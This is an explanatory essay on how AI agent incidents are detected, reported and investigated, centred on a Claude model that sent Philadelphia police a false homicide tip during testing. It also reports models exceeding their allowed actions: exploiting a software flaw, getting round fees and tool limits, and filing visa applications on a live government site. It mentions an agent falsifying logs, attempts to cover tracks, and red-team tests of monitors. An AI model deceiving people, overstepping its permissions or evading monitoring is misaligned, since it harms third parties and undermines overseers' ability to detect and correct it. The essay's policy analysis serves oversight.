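On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits.

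One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

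The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam. *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), from the small news site Novaknown, gives the date Anthropic found the tip, and Hoefer also puts the discovery in late September.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
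|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Suppose all the rules had applied to this model and this place. California's definition would not have covered the tip, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived the police, not its developer. The exception for evaluations would have been irrelevant, since the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. The amended New York law probably would not have covered the tip either. A message in a spam folder causes none of the harms listed in the European rules. Under the OECD's terms, the tip would be a hazard, because a false witness could lead detectives towards an innocent person.

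Under the federal definition, the answer depends on whether the action was "significant" and whether a ban on false statements to the police was an implicit limit. The ban surely was such a limit, but the developer makes that judgement. Another case in Anthropic's report fits the definition more easily. A model had to complete a practice copy of a US government form, and when the copy failed to load, it used the live State Department site. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

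So none of the three laws would have required Anthropic to report the tip, and the public knows about it because the company chose to disclose it. A stricter deadline would have only slightly shortened the delay, which the police called "unacceptable". Seventy-two days passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. If it had been reportable and Anthropic had recognised this on 28 September, New York's deadline would have expired on day 75 and California's on day 87. The tip was in the company's ordinary logs throughout, and an agent that tried to hide its actions could have delayed detection much longer.

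### Reports from people outside the company

People affected by an agent can sometimes see things its developer can't. California and New York accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. The EU code of practice asks companies to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, and to tell users and other third parties how to report them.

The police in Philadelphia had a record that Claude could not alter, but nothing in it showed that an AI system had written it. Hugging Face noticed a serious attack and investigated, but it took days for anyone to trace the attack to OpenAI. Outsiders are good at noticing damage, but they have trouble identifying which company's agent caused it.

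A developer could make the software around its test agents label every web request, so that a website's own logs would show which visits came from those agents. The label would have to come from software that the agent can't edit, and an agent that reached the internet by an unexpected route might send requests without the label.

### Missing logs and near misses

None of the three state and European definitions treats a lost or altered log as an incident in itself. If companies had to report one, the reporting deadline would run from an event they can detect without knowing what the agent did. If the payment company's system numbers each log entry and entry 4,118 is missing, the company would have to report the gap, even if it never learns what the entry contained. Like a broken seal in a nuclear plant, the gap would be a reason to check further, not proof of wrongdoing.

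Such a duty would not cover false entries that an agent makes the system record, because they leave no gap in the numbering. This was the kind of falsification that succeeded at OpenAI. Logs also disappear for ordinary reasons, so the rule would need to focus on gaps that coincide with an agent's activity. The federal guide already recommends retaining evidence and securing the monitors, and Hoefer reports that it also calls for tamper-resistant logs. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas that still need work.

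The federal guide separately defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Near-miss reports are also useful for hidden incidents. An agent that eventually learns to erase its tracks may first make clumsy attempts, and reporting them would warn other developers while the attempts were still easy to see.

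METR already collects cases by behaviour. Its first assessment documented 44 incidents across several companies, including broken sandboxes, fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) rates incidents on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its boundaries and on what it did to avoid detection. A harmless incident can score high on both scales. For example, an agent that edited the payment dashboard and deleted the log of its edit would score high even if the company caught it before any customer lost money.

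### Investigations with guaranteed access

A short incident report rarely explains why a system misbehaved. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish what happened, including whether the agent deceived people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then trace the behaviour to its origin in training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

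Running an automated classifier over the training data could show how often similar behaviour had occurred before anyone noticed. Removing parts of the data and retraining could show which parts had caused the behaviour, but would be much more expensive. The classifier matters more for a developer's reporting record because it searches for incidents that the developer never counted.

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president (Painter, 2026) told senators on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done. The testimony covered the Hugging Face incident, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. METR could examine the Hugging Face incident only on terms it agreed with OpenAI.

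Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has its own technical staff, and can work with groups like METR. They argue that no US agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. A bipartisan bill would set up a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

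The power to compel documents is useful only if the documents still exist. OpenAI deactivated its research model before outsiders could rerun it, so a guarantee of access would also have to require developers to preserve the models involved. If an investigation could begin only after a developer filed a report, unreported incidents would go uninvestigated. The investigating body would therefore need to be able to open cases based on accounts from victims or employees, and perhaps to sample transcripts from companies that have reported nothing.

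### Why more reporting could backfire

Broader definitions could overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports, and Anthropic's own searches give an idea of how many. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, which it found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, wider search of 481 million transcripts. A first automated stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a second found four serious incidents. If a rule had required a report for every transcript flagged in the first stage, the regulator would have received 2.3 million reports for each serious incident.

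Near misses have no natural lower limit on severity, so a regulator could ask for individual reports only above a set threshold and for totals below it, with random checks of the cases behind the totals. The checks matter because the company would still decide whether each case meets the threshold.

Confidentiality is a reasonable objection to full publication. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Full transcripts can also contain trade secrets and instructions for hacking. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports a compromise from researchers at the University of Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI, in which companies would publish redacted or aggregate figures and give the complete data to a designated auditor, such as a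 national AI safety institute. This would do little to hinder investigation, provided the auditor can say publicly when the published figures don't match the complete data.

The hardest objection to answer is that reporting duties may discourage developers from looking for incidents, since a company that reads few transcripts produces less evidence against itself. A candid report can help prevent the next incident, but Hoefer notes that it is just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Senator Josh Hawley proposed making developers pay for any damage their systems cause, and that a legal group had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

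Protecting the contents of honest reports from use in court would weaken this incentive, but it would disadvantage the people an incident has harmed. New York took a milder approach. According to Berman and Oberfield, reporting companies there can qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties did. Neither measure affects a company that has decided not to look for incidents. To address that, the law would have to require a minimum amount of monitoring, or treat a developer as knowing what it would have found in a reasonable search of its own logs. Under the second rule, the argument over the Philadelphia tip would be about how soon Anthropic should have searched.

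### What a count of incidents measures

The number of incidents a developer reports equals the number that occurred, times the share it detected, times the share of detected incidents it reported. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 200 and detects 10%. If both report every incident they detect, the first reports 32 and the second reports 20, so the developer with five times as many incidents looks safer.

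Detection differs between companies. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and reviews each session roughly 30 minutes later, while at Anthropic people read about thirty summaries a week at the end of a layered automated process. These figures describe coverage and staffing, so they can't show which company misses more. Tests of the monitors are better evidence of what they miss. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

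A rising count may also mean a company has searched harder. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. The total rose from three to four because Anthropic looked again, not because Claude had become worse over the summer. Less than three weeks after publishing the result of the wider search, Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip, which it considers much less severe than the four break-ins.

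Public databases filter incidents further. The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify reports that other people have submitted to an incident database, so it would miss an incident that nobody submitted even if the models classified every report correctly. MIT was still testing whether the models classify reports as consistently as experts do.

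Counts are still useful as lower bounds. Twenty visa applications prove that the behaviour happened at least 20 times, and 44 cases across several companies rule out one developer's mistake as the explanation. A count can't be turned into a rate without also knowing how many runs took place and what share of incidents the search would have found.

Two searches can help estimate that share. If one finds 30 incidents, another finds 20, and 10 are on both lists, the first search found half of the incidents on the second list. If the searches are independent, the first probably found about half of all the incidents, which suggests a total of about 60. But two scans of the same transcripts are not independent. If an agent has falsified an entry, both scans may miss it, the lists will overlap almost perfectly, and the estimated total will be too low.

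Reports from outsiders make a better second list. If members of the public reported 20 confirmed incidents to California, and the developer had already found five of them itself, its estimated detection rate for that kind of incident would be about 25%. The estimate would cover only incidents visible to outsiders, so it would miss cases where an agent tampers with its own developer's monitoring, the behaviour SB 53's fourth category was written to catch.
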